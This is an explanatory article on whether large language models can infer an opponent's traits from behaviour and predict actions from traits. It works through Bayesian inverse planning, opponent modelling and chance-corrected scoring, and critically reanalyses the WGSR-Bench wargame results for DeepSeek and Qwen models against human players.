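# Theory of mind in large language models: inferring an opponent's traits from behaviour and predicting actions from traits

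## The two tasks and how they are connected

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and lasting dispositions to others. Psychologists have studied it in children, adults and apes since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of that work tests whether a model can infer what a character in a story believes. A smaller part tests whether a model can infer what kind of player its opponent is and predict what that player will do.

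In a game of many rounds, a player can either attack, which may win or lose a lot of ground, or hold, which brings a small, safe gain. An observer watches one player for five rounds and sees attack, attack, hold, attack, attack. Deciding from these actions whether the player likes risk is trait attribution, where a trait is a lasting disposition that shapes choices. In action prediction, an observer who has seen no rounds but has reliable information that the player likes risk predicts the player's next move. In a history-based forecast, the observer predicts the sixth round from the first five, without a description of the player. This takes both skills, first inferring the trait from the actions and then predicting the next action from the trait, unless the observer uses a shortcut, such as betting that a player who has mostly attacked will attack again.

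Researchers also call trait attribution "bottom-up", because it starts from observed behaviour, and action prediction "top-down". *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored language models and people on both tasks in a wargame. The models trailed people overall on each task and did worse at prediction than at attribution. Whether such a gap between prediction and attribution points to a weakness in the models depends on how the two tasks are related and how hard each would be for an observer who made no mistakes.

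### Lasting traits and passing states

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. In their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. Their examples of such states included purpose, which they thought people impute most widely, as well as knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour.

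Most of the states on that list are temporary, whereas traits persist across situations. A player's belief that a hill is undefended lasts only until a scout reports otherwise, and the desire to take the hill lasts only until it is captured. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) distinguishes the general preferences and knowledge that a person carries across situations from the particular goals and beliefs that the person forms in each one. Two traits matter most for the wargame evidence. Risk preference is a player's tendency to seek or avoid uncertain outcomes, and reward horizon is the tendency to favour immediate gains or larger later ones.

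Many theory-of-mind tests for language models cover only passing mental states. In the best-known version of the standard test, the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child (or the model) must say where Sally will look for it. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes theory of mind as the ability to track the mental states of others, and then discusses tasks of this kind. The correct answer depends on Sally's belief and her wish to have the marble, not on whether she is cautious or reckless, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can infer such traits. People infer a wider range of things in everyday life. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists habits and intelligence, alongside beliefs and preferences, among the things that observers infer from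 behaviour.

Opponent modelling means building a description of another player that helps to anticipate what that player will do. The term comes from chess and other competitive games, but Albrecht and Stone (2017) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that many researchers now use it for any modelling of other agents. They define a model of an agent broadly, as a function that takes some of the history of play and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its current plan, or its class of behaviour (for example, "aggressive"). A player can use a predicted class to pick a strategy that works well against it, and a predicted action to compute a best response, the action that does best against what the opponent is expected to do.

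An opponent model need not include the opponent's mental states. It could be just a table of how often the other player has attacked. Opponent modelling and theory of mind therefore overlap but are not the same, and doing well in a game is only indirect evidence of theory of mind.

### From trait to action and back

Attribution and prediction are connected by a forward model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with given traits, beliefs and desires in a given situation. A very small model is enough for the game above. A risk-seeker attacks in 70% of rounds and holds in the rest, while a risk-averse player attacks in 30%. The two types are equally common, no player changes type, and each round is independent of the others.

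Cognitive scientists usually derive such percentages from what a person values. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, set out a standard rule of this sort, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility, that is, with its worth to the chooser. If U(j) is the utility of option j, then

P(choose j) = exp(U(j)) / [sum of exp(U(k)) over all options k].

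Under this rule, a player who values attacking 0.85 units more than holding will attack 70% of the time. Psychologists call the rule noisily rational because players choose better options more often, but not always.

Action prediction uses the forward model as it stands. Trait attribution needs its inversion, the use of Bayes' rule to run the model backwards from an action to the traits or mental states that probably produced it:

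P(trait | actions) ∝ P(actions | trait) × P(trait).

The left side is the probability of the trait once the observer has seen the actions. On the right, P(actions | trait) comes directly from the forward model, and P(trait), the prior, is how common the trait was to begin with. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every possible trait and rescales the results to add up to 1.

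The forward model gives four attacks and one hold a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.072, for a risk-seeker and 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.0057, for a risk-averse player. The actions are nearly thirteen times as probable for the risk-seeker. Because the priors are equal, they cancel out, and the probability that the player is a risk-seeker is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.0057), or about 93%.

A history-based forecast takes one more step. The observer asks what each type would do next and weights the answers by the probabilities just found:

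P(next action | past actions) = sum over traits of P(next action | trait) × P(trait | past actions).

Here the probability of another attack is 0.93 × 0.70 + 0.07 × 0.30, or about 67%. This forecast is much less certain than the trait attribution it is based on. Even complete certainty about the trait would raise the probability only to 70%.

### What one coherent model requires

Someone who reasons from a single coherent forward model of how traits produce actions can do both tasks, because they can use the same model to predict actions from traits and to infer traits from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the mark of a genuine theory of mind as having a single causal account of how mental states produce behaviour, and being able to use it both to predict behaviour and to explain it.

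The answers in one direction therefore constrain those in the other. An observer who accepts the 70% and 30% figures and puts the chance of a risk-seeker at 93% must put the chance of an attack in the sixth round at 67%. An observer who answers 40% is predicting by some other rule or ignoring the attribution. Muchovej and colleagues also describe a looser check that does not assume Bayesian reasoning. A person or model that infers a mental state to explain an action should predict that action when starting from that state. GPT-4o, the language model they examined, fell short on both checks.

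However, coherent answers can still be inaccurate. An observer might wrongly think that risk-seekers attack 60% of the time and risk-averse players 40%. After the same five rounds, this observer would put the chance of a risk-seeker at 77% and the chance of another attack at 55%. Both figures follow correctly from the mistaken forward model, and both are too low. A test that asked only for labels would not reveal these errors, because "risk-seeker" and "attack" are still the best answers. Testers can therefore learn far more about whether the two directions agree by asking for probabilities than by asking for single choices.

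### Inverse planning as a theory of how people read actions

Psychologists proposed inversion as an account of human thought before anyone tried it on language models. The theory of inverse planning holds that an observer has an intuitive model of how a roughly rational person plans, and inverts that model to infer the person's goal from their actions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) showed how such a model could both infer an agent's goal and predict its actions in new situations. Their 2009 study tested the theory in detail.

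The participants watched animated dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. The forward model assumed that an alien tends to take the shortest path to its goal but sometimes strays. In one maze, an alien went around a wall. When the wall was solid, people rated goals A and B about equally likely at that point, because the route was the shortest way to either. When the wall had a gap, people rated B markedly less likely after the same steps, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The ratings therefore depended on paths the alien could have taken but did not, as one would expect if people were using a forward model.

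Baker and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, which takes an alien's goal to be whatever it last moved towards. This rule matched people's judgements about goals well but their predictions of actions poorly. When participants judged which goal an alien had at an earlier point on its path, their answers correlated at 0.95 with the best inverse-planning model and at 0.91 with the simple rule. In another experiment, participants saw complete journeys and then predicted which of two paths the same alien would take from a new starting point. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 with a model that allowed for stops along the way, but at only 0.54 with a version of the simple rule extended to cover prediction.

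These fits are close, but they are to averaged judgments from small groups (16 people in the study of earlier goals, 23 in the study of predictions), and they concern goals in mazes, not dispositions. The model that best matched people's inferences about goals allowed an alien to change goals on the way, but for prediction that model did no better than the crude rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains everything they have seen in the task at hand. Their results support inversion as a method but do not show that people use one fixed forward model for both tasks.

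Richer forward models include beliefs as well as desires, and the same movements can then support different conclusions. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) give an example in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. A diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, then turns round and eats at the Chinese restaurant, although a Mexican one was also open. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the walk suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best, Chinese next and Mexican least. If it was open, the same walk suggests no firm preference. Gelpí and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is given the moves. In chain-of-thought, by contrast, the language model writes out its reasoning before it answers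 and carries out the whole inference itself.

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* provides evidence closer to the case of an opponent. People playing a predator-prey game inferred, from behaviour alone, how much weight a virtual predator gave to different features of its surroundings. They learned both these preferences and the predator's pattern of moves, but the preferences are more useful when the surroundings change.

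### Shortcuts around the trait

Albrecht and Stone describe two methods that show the same contrast in computer programs. In type-based reasoning, a program assumes that the opponent belongs to one of several known types and uses the actions so far to compute how likely each type is, as in the five-round example. In fictitious play, an early method from game theory, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the probabilities of the next move. After four attacks in five rounds, fictitious play puts the chance of another attack at 80%, while type-based reasoning with the two types in the example puts it at 67%. Both methods favour "attack", so a forced choice between "attack" and "hold" would not reveal which method was used.

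The two methods give different predictions when the situation changes. Suppose that before the sixth round a flood makes holding risky and attacking safe. An observer who relies on the table of frequencies still expects an attack, while one who has inferred a taste for risk now expects the player to hold. Premack and Woodruff similarly wrote that people rely on learned associations in highly familiar situations and on theories in new ones. Critics of the chimpanzee research went further with the "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", which *Chimpanzee minds* sets out. Under this hypothesis, an ape that has seen many threat displays can sort them into one category and expect a charge to follow, without thinking about what the other ape wants.

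Action prediction also has shortcuts, even though the observer is given the trait. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes causal theory of mind, which understands mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which only maps cues about mental states to behaviour. Because "likes risk" and "attack" often appear together in text, a language model could associate them and be right in most rounds, though not after the flood. Premack and Woodruff raised another possibility, which they called empathy, where the observer predicts what it would do in the other's place. They proposed checking whether the answers change depending on who is being observed. In the attack game, an observer who relied on empathy alone would make the same prediction for a gambler and a miser.

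Albrecht and Stone point out that type-based reasoning may also lead to wrong predictions if the opponent's true type is missing from the list, and that the computed probabilities do not show when this has happened. For example, an observer might allow for only two types, risk-seeking and risk-averse, when the player is neither and copies whatever the other side did last. Against an aggressive enemy, this player will attack round after round, and the observer will become increasingly certain that the player is a risk-seeker.

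### Why a perfect observer earns unequal scores

The example so far has concerned one player, but a test averages over many. To see what we can and cannot learn from an average score, suppose an observer who knows the forward model exactly watches a large number of opponents for five rounds each.

| Attacks in five rounds | Share of opponents | Probability that the player is a risk-seeker | Probability of an attack in round six |
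|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 99% | 69% |
| 4 | 19% | 93% | 67% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 22% | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 19% | 7% | 33% |
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 31% |

The best policy for attribution is to answer "risk-seeker" after three or more attacks and "risk-averse" otherwise, which gives the right trait about 84% of the time over all opponents. For action prediction, the observer knows the trait, answers "attack" for every risk-seeker and "hold" for everyone else, and is right 70% of the time. This is the highest accuracy possible, because players depart from their type in the remaining 30% of rounds. The history-based forecast is harder still, with an accuracy of about 63%, because the observer infers the right trait in only 84% of cases. It then predicts the action correctly 70% of the time in those cases and 30% of the time in the other 16%.

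Even an observer with no defect therefore scores 14 points lower on prediction than on attribution. The size of this gap depends partly on how much behaviour the test designer chooses to show. If the test had shown one round instead of five, attribution would have scored 70%, the same as prediction. With nine rounds it would have scored 90%, while prediction from a known trait would have stayed at 70%. This is because noise partly averages out over several observed actions, but not in the single action being predicted.

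Predicting actions can also be more accurate than inferring traits. If the ground favours attack so strongly that risk-seekers attack 95% of the time and risk-averse players 60%, an observer who sees one round names the trait correctly in 67.5% of cases, while an observer who knows the trait predicts the action correctly in 77.5%. The higher score isn't evidence that the second observer used the trait, because "attack" is the best answer for both types and always giving it would produce the same score.

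Scores also depend on the ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct and where the tester got it. The ceiling of 70% applies if the correct answer is what the player did next. Many tests instead count as correct the action that the question's writer thinks best fits the stated trait. This removes the player's noise from the answer key, and an observer who shares the writer's opinion can score 100%. Attribution raises the same issue, since the label "risk-seeker" may come from an expert who watched the game, from a questionnaire, or from the code of a programmed player, and these sources may give different labels.

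Tasks differ, finally, in how much a guess is worth. The chance level is the score that guessing would earn: 50% with two equally likely options and 25% with four. Attribution questions often offer two labels, as in the wargame benchmark, while prediction questions may offer a longer list of actions. To compare them, researchers can correct each score for chance:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

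The result is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect record, and negative for anything worse than guessing. A score of 60% with two options becomes 0.20, and a score of 45% with four options becomes 0.27, so the lower raw score is the better performance.

The correction adjusts only for the number of options. All three tasks in the five-round example have two options, yet the perfect observer's corrected scores still differ, at 0.67 for attribution, 0.40 for prediction from a known trait and 0.27 for the forecast. Removing the noise as well would require replacing the 1 in the formula with the best achievable score, and the perfect observer would then score 1 on every task. A researcher can calculate this ceiling for a programmed opponent but has to estimate it for human players, for instance from how often they repeat their own choice when they meet the same situation again. A player who attacks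 70% of the time, deciding independently on each occasion, will repeat their previous choice only 58% of the time.

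## A wargame benchmark that scored both tasks

A wargame is a simulated battle in which opposing sides move military units across a map, usually a grid of hexagons. In June 2025 Yin and colleagues published WGSR-Bench, a set of 1,208 questions about such games, to measure how well language models reason about strategy. Separate parts test whether a model understands the situation on the map, understands the opponent, and can form a sound plan. The part about opponents, PsyR-OM-Bench, has 420 questions from replays of real wargames and scores trait attribution and action prediction separately.

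### The questions and the participants

Yin and colleagues' questions concern risk preference (risk-seeking or risk-averse) and reward horizon (short-term or long-term). In the attribution questions, a model sees part of a player's sequence of moves and must infer one of these traits. In the prediction questions, the model receives the opponent's risk and reward preferences and picks the opponent's most plausible next action from several options.

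Wargames suit this purpose because a position often has more than one good move. If only one move made sense, cautious and reckless players would both choose it, and an observer could not tell them apart. Having several good moves also makes traits harder to infer, because one action can have several motives. A player who rushes towards an objective may enjoy risk or may want the points now. Real players have both a risk preference and a reward horizon, so anyone inferring one from a replay has to separate it from the other.

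Yin and colleagues tested three language models: DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It made R1 by further training the base version of V3 to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, is a family of models of very different sizes, and the table of results lists only "Qwen3" without giving a size.

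The human participants formed three groups, labelled general, professional and elite. The general participants had no professional training in game theory or psychology.

### The scores

Each cell in this table gives the attribution score first and the prediction score second, both out of 100. The last column is the simple mean of the four categories.

| Participant | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | Long-term | Short-term | Mean |
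|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 81.4 / 86.3 | 89.3 / 83.8 | 83.3 / 89.8 | 87.8 / 93.7 | 85.5 / 88.4 |
| Elite | 82.9 / 83.0 | 84.2 / 82.7 | 87.4 / 85.4 | 88.3 / 89.0 | 85.7 / 85.0 |
| General | 80.6 / 80.0 | 84.1 / 83.5 | 72.8 / 84.1 | 72.0 / 82.7 | 77.4 / 82.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.6 / 31.1 | 43.1 / 21.9 | 84.0 / 60.6 | 45.2 / 48.3 | 56.7 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3 | 38.2 / 35.2 | 47.1 / 33.2 | 68.0 / 61.5 | 58.1 / 42.7 | 52.9 / 43.2 |
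| DeepSeek V3 | 30.9 / 30.7 | 50.9 / 28.3 | 80.0 / 60.6 | 41.9 / 48.3 | 50.9 / 42.0 |

All three models had a lower mean score for prediction than for attribution, by about 16 points for R1, 10 for Qwen3 and 9 for V3. But R1 and V3 both scored higher on prediction for short-term players, and V3 scored almost the same on both tasks for risk-seeking players.

Two of the three human groups, by contrast, scored higher on prediction than on inference, general participants by 5 points and professionals by 3. The elite group scored slightly lower on prediction. The general participants' gap comes entirely from reward horizon. They were about 11 points better at predicting from a known reward horizon than at inferring one, but did equally well on both tasks for risk preference.

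The gap between people and models is much larger than any of these differences. General participants beat the best model by about 21 points on attribution and 39 on prediction. Expertise seems to have mattered little for these questions, since the elite group's overall score was only about 8 points higher than that of general participants. On the planning part of WGSR-Bench, by contrast, general participants averaged 45.0, the elite group 92.3, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.0. That part tested other models and used a language model to grade the answers, so its scores are not comparable with those on the questions about opponents. Still, the contrast suggests that the questions about opponents require common sense about people more than skill at wargames.

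In one category, recognising long-term players, the models did about as well as the professionals. R1 scored 84.0 and V3 scored 80.0, compared with 83.3 for the professionals and 72.8 for the general participants. Yin and colleagues nevertheless write that people outperform models on every dimension.

### Pattern matching and simulation

Yin and colleagues expected attribution to be easier for the models. They argue that a model can infer a trait from behaviour largely by pattern matching, because its training text contains many statistical links between how people act and what they are like. To predict an action from a trait, it would have to simulate the opponent by working out that player's goals in a new position and comparing the outcomes of different moves. After seeing the scores, they describe the models as better at induction (inferring a general description from cases) than at deduction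 (applying that description to a case).

The human scores do not support the idea that prediction is harder in itself, because people should then have found it harder too. Yin and colleagues can reply that people simulate one another easily and models cannot. This may be true, but the benchmark does not measure simulation separately, so the only evidence that models lack this ability is the gap that the lack is supposed to explain.

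The explanation also has a theoretical problem. For an observer who reasons from a forward model, which predicts actions from traits, attribution takes more steps than prediction because the observer must also invert the model. Prediction can be harder only for an observer who has a shortcut for attributing traits and no equally good shortcut for predicting actions. But text that links recklessness with charging uphill would help a model both infer the trait from the charge and predict the charge from the trait. The explanation needs a reason why such associations work in only one direction, and Yin and colleagues do not give one.

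If models predict poorly because they don't simulate the opponent step by step, a model that writes out its reasoning should gain most on prediction. The two DeepSeek models provide weak evidence against this explanation. R1, which writes out its reasoning, scored about 6 points higher than V3 on attribution but about 1.5 points lower on prediction. However, these differences are small enough to be noise, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily include a simulation of the opponent.

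Yin and colleagues also suggest that training text consists mostly of cautious, conventional behaviour, which would leave models poorly prepared for aggressive opponents. In attribution, Qwen3 and V3 scored higher for risk-averse players than for risk-seeking ones, which fits this suggestion, but R1 did the opposite. In prediction, all three models scored lower for risk-averse opponents, whose behaviour should be the most familiar to them if the suggestion is right.

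### Whether models use the traits they infer

Yin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people seem to use the traits they infer when they predict actions, whereas models seem to treat attribution and prediction as "loosely coupled tasks" and fail to use their inferences in later planning. If this were right, it would matter more than the size of the gap, because a player who correctly identifies a reckless opponent but plans as if the opponent were cautious gains nothing from the identification.

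The benchmark cannot test this claim because its prediction questions state the opponent's traits, so no participant had to use an inferred trait. A model that answers these questions badly has failed to predict an action from a given trait, but that doesn't show whether it can use traits it has inferred itself. The human participants also received the traits, so their high prediction scores are not evidence that they transfer anything from one task to the other.

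The scores by category do not suggest loose coupling either. On both tasks, each model scored highest in the long-term category and did worse with risk preference than with reward horizon. The professionals were less consistent between tasks, scoring highest on risk-averse players in attribution and lowest on them in prediction. Four averages per participant cannot establish much, but if coupling means doing well and badly on the same categories in both tasks, the models show more of it than the professionals do.

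A direct test would need three conditions with the same replays. In the first, the model would forecast a player's next action from the player's moves alone. In the second, the tester would ask the model to name the player's trait from those moves, then start a new session, supply that answer and ask for the next action. In the third, the tester would supply the correct trait instead. If the model forecasts well with the correct trait but badly with its own answer, the problem is in how it infers traits. If it forecasts equally well with either but worse from the moves alone, it can infer a trait and use one but fails to do both together. Only this last result would show the failure that Yin and colleagues describe.

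Yin and colleagues also built an agent, a program in which a language model plays whole wargames. Such an agent could in principle show whether understanding the opponent better wins more games, but theirs was incomplete. They were still working on how to combine situation awareness, opponent modelling and planning, so the version they tested planned from its observations of the game. It won about 41% of its games against two demonstration opponents, which does not show whether models can use what they infer about an opponent.

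### A lean towards "long-term"

R1 scored 84.0 for recognising long-term players and 45.2 for recognising short-term ones. Yin and colleagues treat these scores as a strength and a weakness, and attribute the difference partly to training that favours extended planning. But if the question offered only the answers "long-term" and "short-term", the two scores are not independent, because a model that always answered "long-term" would score 100 on long-term players and 0 on short-term ones.

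Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the habit of favouring one answer. Psychologists use it wherever people have to discriminate between two types of stimulus, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas. Applied to reward horizon, a "hit" is the answer "long-term" for a player who really is long-term, and a "false alarm" is the same answer for a short-term player. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

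d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of player apart says "long-term" equally often for both and gets a d′ of 0, however often that is. The measure of bias, c, is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A value of 0 means no lean towards either answer, and here a negative value means a lean towards "long-term".

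R1's hit rate is 84.0%. It correctly identified 45.2% of short-term players, so with two options it must have called the other 54.8% long-term. Its sensitivity is therefore z(0.840) − z(0.548) = 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.87. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other participants.

| Participant | "Long-term" for long-term players | "Long-term" for short-term players | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
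| Elite | 87.4% | 11.7% | 2.34 | 0.02 |
| Professionals | 83.3% | 12.2% | 2.13 | 0.10 |
| General | 72.8% | 28.0% | 1.19 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.0% | 54.8% | 0.87 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3 | 68.0% | 41.9% | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0% | 58.1% | 0.64 | −0.52 |

R1 and the professionals recognised almost the same share of long-term players, but R1 also labelled more than half of the short-term players as long-term, compared with one in eight for the professionals. V3 scored 12 points higher than Qwen3 at recognising long-term players, but nearly all of that advantage comes from its tendency to answer "long-term". The two models are about equally good at telling the two kinds of player apart. None of the human groups has a noticeable bias towards either answer.

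The models had some ability to recognise reward horizon. An unbiased observer with R1's sensitivity would be right about 67% of the time in each category, slightly above R1's actual average of 64.6%. The bias therefore slightly lowered R1's overall accuracy. It explains why the models' accuracy differs so much between the categories, but it did not raise their attribution scores, so it cannot have caused the gap between attribution and prediction.

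Other researchers have found the same problem in quite different tests of language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) shows that common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy mix sensitivity with a general tendency to be confident or cautious, so models with different combinations of the two can score alike. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and c to measure its overall readiness to refuse.

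For risk preference, with "risk-seeking" as the answer to detect, d′ is −0.06 for R1, −0.37 for Qwen3 and −0.48 for V3. The negative values mean that the models answered "risk-seeking" more often for cautious players than for reckless ones. The models may have interpreted signs of risk preference in reverse, for instance by taking a bold attack as a sign that the player was confident of a safe win. They may also have been guessing and scored below 50 by chance, since V3's average of 40.9 is only just within the range expected from guessing between two answers on about a hundred questions. Or the questions may have offered more than two answers, in which case scores below 50 are unsurprising and the false-alarm rates in the table are too high.

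### How many answers each question offered

The number of options matters even more when comparing the two tasks. Yin and colleagues describe attribution as a judgement between risk-seeking and risk-averse, or between short-term and long-term, which suggests two options. They describe prediction as a choice from "a set of multiple-choice options". They do not give the number of options when describing either task. A score of 40.5 is well above chance with four options but below chance with two.

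The following table gives scores for four possible designs, corrected for chance so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect record earns 1. Each cell again gives attribution first and prediction second.

| Options for attribution and for prediction | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 | General participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.13 / −0.19 | 0.06 / −0.14 | 0.02 / −0.16 | 0.55 / 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
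| 2 and 4 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.77 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.77 |

With equal numbers of options, the models remain better at attribution. With two options for attribution and four for prediction, all three models are better at prediction, as the general participants are. Even three options for prediction would reverse the order for Qwen3 and V3 and make R1's two scores nearly equal. The main finding of this part of the benchmark therefore depends on the number of options in each task, which Yin and colleagues do not report.

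Two remarks in the paper suggest how many options the questions had. The first is that the models' overall scores, which run from 45.9 to 49.1, are above the random baseline. That cannot be true if every question had two options, because the baseline would then be 50. The second is that models often inferred risk preference at near-random levels. Their scores for this run from 30.9 to 54.6, with most between 43 and 55, which fits a chance level of 50 better than one of 25. Together, the remarks favour two options for attribution and more than two for prediction, the design under which the gap shrinks or reverses.

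However, Yin and colleagues also say that models had trouble with vague wording such as "moderately high risk". If phrases like this were among the possible answers, attribution questions used a scale with more than two steps, and the chance level was lower. A question could also have asked for both traits at once, which would make four combinations. Under either design, the models would probably still be better at attribution. The remarks are too brief to show which design was used, but someone with access to the questions could quickly check.

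General participants score far higher than the models on both tasks under all four designs. Whether the models fall further behind on prediction depends on how the gap is measured. With two and four options, R1 trails the general participants by more on prediction (0.56) than on attribution (0.41), but its corrected score is about a quarter of theirs on each task. Qwen3 and V3 score a larger fraction of the human score on prediction than on attribution.

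On average, the three models scored lower on risk preference than on reward horizon in both tasks. Attribution scores averaged 44.1 for risk preference and 62.9 for reward horizon, and prediction scores averaged 30.1 and 53.7. The gap between traits is thus about 19 points on attribution and 24 on prediction, while the gap between tasks is only 14 points for risk preference and 9 for reward horizon. The gap between traits is also more reliable because it compares scores within one task, so it does not depend on how many options each task had, provided that questions about the two traits had the same number. Unlike the models, professionals inferred the two traits equally well, and general participants were 10 points better at inferring risk preference than reward horizon.

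If prediction questions did have four options, R1's average of 26.5 for predicting from risk preference is about what guessing would score, while its 54.5 for reward horizon is more than twice that. The models' main difficulty would then be with the concept of risk in this game, both when inferring an opponent's risk preference and when predicting actions from it, and prediction itself would be a secondary difficulty.

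### What counted as the right answer

Noise in players' behaviour lowers even a perfect observer's prediction score, but it cannot explain the models' gap. Professionals scored 88.4 on prediction, so the best achievable score must be at least about that high, while the models scored about 40.

The high human scores also suggest that the question's writers marked the action that best fits the trait as correct, rather than the action the player in the replay took next. Untrained people picked the correct answer from several options more than 80% of the time. If the answers were the players' real actions, the players must have followed their stated traits closely enough to be that predictable, which seems less likely. The instruction to pick the most plausible action also suggests that the writers judged which answer was correct. If so, people who share the writers' culture and training would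 have an advantage, and a model could lose points for an answer that other experts would defend.

The attribution questions raise a similar doubt, because Yin and colleagues do not explain how players in the replays were labelled risk-seeking or long-term. If an expert judged this from the replay, the questions test agreement with that expert. The labels could also have come from a questionnaire the player filled in, and the traits it measured may hardly show in the moves.

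*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives a reason to take this last possibility seriously. In its experiment, 341 people first completed a task with real rewards that measured their willingness to take risks. They then played a game representing a race to develop AI, in which they could choose unsafe moves. Their measured risk preference had almost no relation to how often they played unsafely (a correlation of −0.015). An observer trying to infer the measured trait from play in that game would do no better than chance, however skilled at reading people. The game is not a wargame, and traits may show more clearly over a long battle. But when a test takes its trait labels from one source and its behaviour from another, its designers have to show that the two are connected.

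Researchers can avoid the problem by programming the opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), for example, the simulator stores the exact probability of the opponent's next action before each round, so forecasts can be scored against it without human judgment. However, a program may behave very differently from a person.

Yin and colleagues print no sample questions from this part of the benchmark, so readers cannot check whether the wording of the options gives the answer away (as "launch a daring assault" would for a risk-seeker), whether more than one option is defensible, or how many moves the attribution questions show. They do suggest that short or ambiguous sequences of moves made it hard for models to tell risk-seeking play from random play.

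People and models may also have seen different material. All three models accept only text, so they must have received the replays as written descriptions. A person watching the replay on a map would have had an easier task than a model reading a list of moves and coordinates. The planning part of WGSR-Bench showed its participants pictures of the map. If people also saw a map for the opponent questions, part of the gap between people and models reflects the difficulty of reconstructing a battle from text, which has little to do with theory of mind.

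### How precise the scores are

Yin and colleagues report no error bars. If the 420 questions divide evenly between the two tasks and each model answered every question once, the choice of questions alone would give each model's gap between attribution and prediction a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. R1's gap of 16 points is well outside this margin, and the gaps of 10 for Qwen3 and 9 for V3 are at its edge. Each category would have about 52 questions, giving a score a margin of 13 or 14 points. Chance could therefore explain most differences between models within a category, but not the contrast between R1's 84.0 and 45.2.

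All three models show a gap in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set of prediction questions would have lowered all three prediction scores. R1 and V3 also share a base model, and their prediction scores for long-term and short-term players are identical to the decimal.

Readers can't estimate even a rough margin of error for the human groups, because it is unclear how many of WGSR-Bench's roughly 150 volunteers answered the questions about opponents, how they were divided among the three groups, or how many questions each person saw. The professionals' advantage of 3 points on prediction and the elite group's disadvantage of less than 1 point may well be noise. The general participants' 5-point difference is somewhat more reliable because it comes from two categories with differences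 of about 11 points each, but nobody outside the project can calculate the probability that it arose by chance.

Several summary figures in the text do not match the table of scores. For R1, Yin and colleagues give 55.8 for what they call risk recognition and 42.2 for prediction. The simple means from the table are 48.9 for inferring risk preference, 56.7 for attribution as a whole and 40.5 for prediction. They also report that the models scored 59.7 on questions about reward and 39.5 on questions about risk, but the simple means over the three models are 58.3 and 37.1. The corresponding human figures, 88.7 and 85.2, match the professionals' simple means.

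There are similar discrepancies between the overall scores and the averages of the eight category scores. The general participants scored 77.9 overall, but their category scores average 80.0, and the professionals scored 85.7 against an average of 86.9. Different numbers of questions in each category could explain some of this. Different weights for the two tasks would not explain it, because no single pair of weights applied to the attribution and prediction means reproduces all six overall scores.

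These discrepancies are small, and the gap between the tasks appears with either set of figures. In the table, however, the models differ from one another more on attribution than on prediction in three of the four categories. Attribution scores for risk-seeking players range from 30.9 to 54.6, while the widest range in prediction is from 21.9 to 33.2. These figures contradict Yin and colleagues' statement that the models differed more on prediction, from which they infer that top-down reasoning is especially sensitive to a model's design and training.

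### Newer models and newer tests

The three models were between two and six months old when WGSR-Bench appeared. By December 2026 they were several generations behind the strongest systems, so their scores no longer show what language models can do. The benchmark could still help test whether models are better at inferring an opponent's traits than at predicting its actions, but that would require giving current models the same questions.

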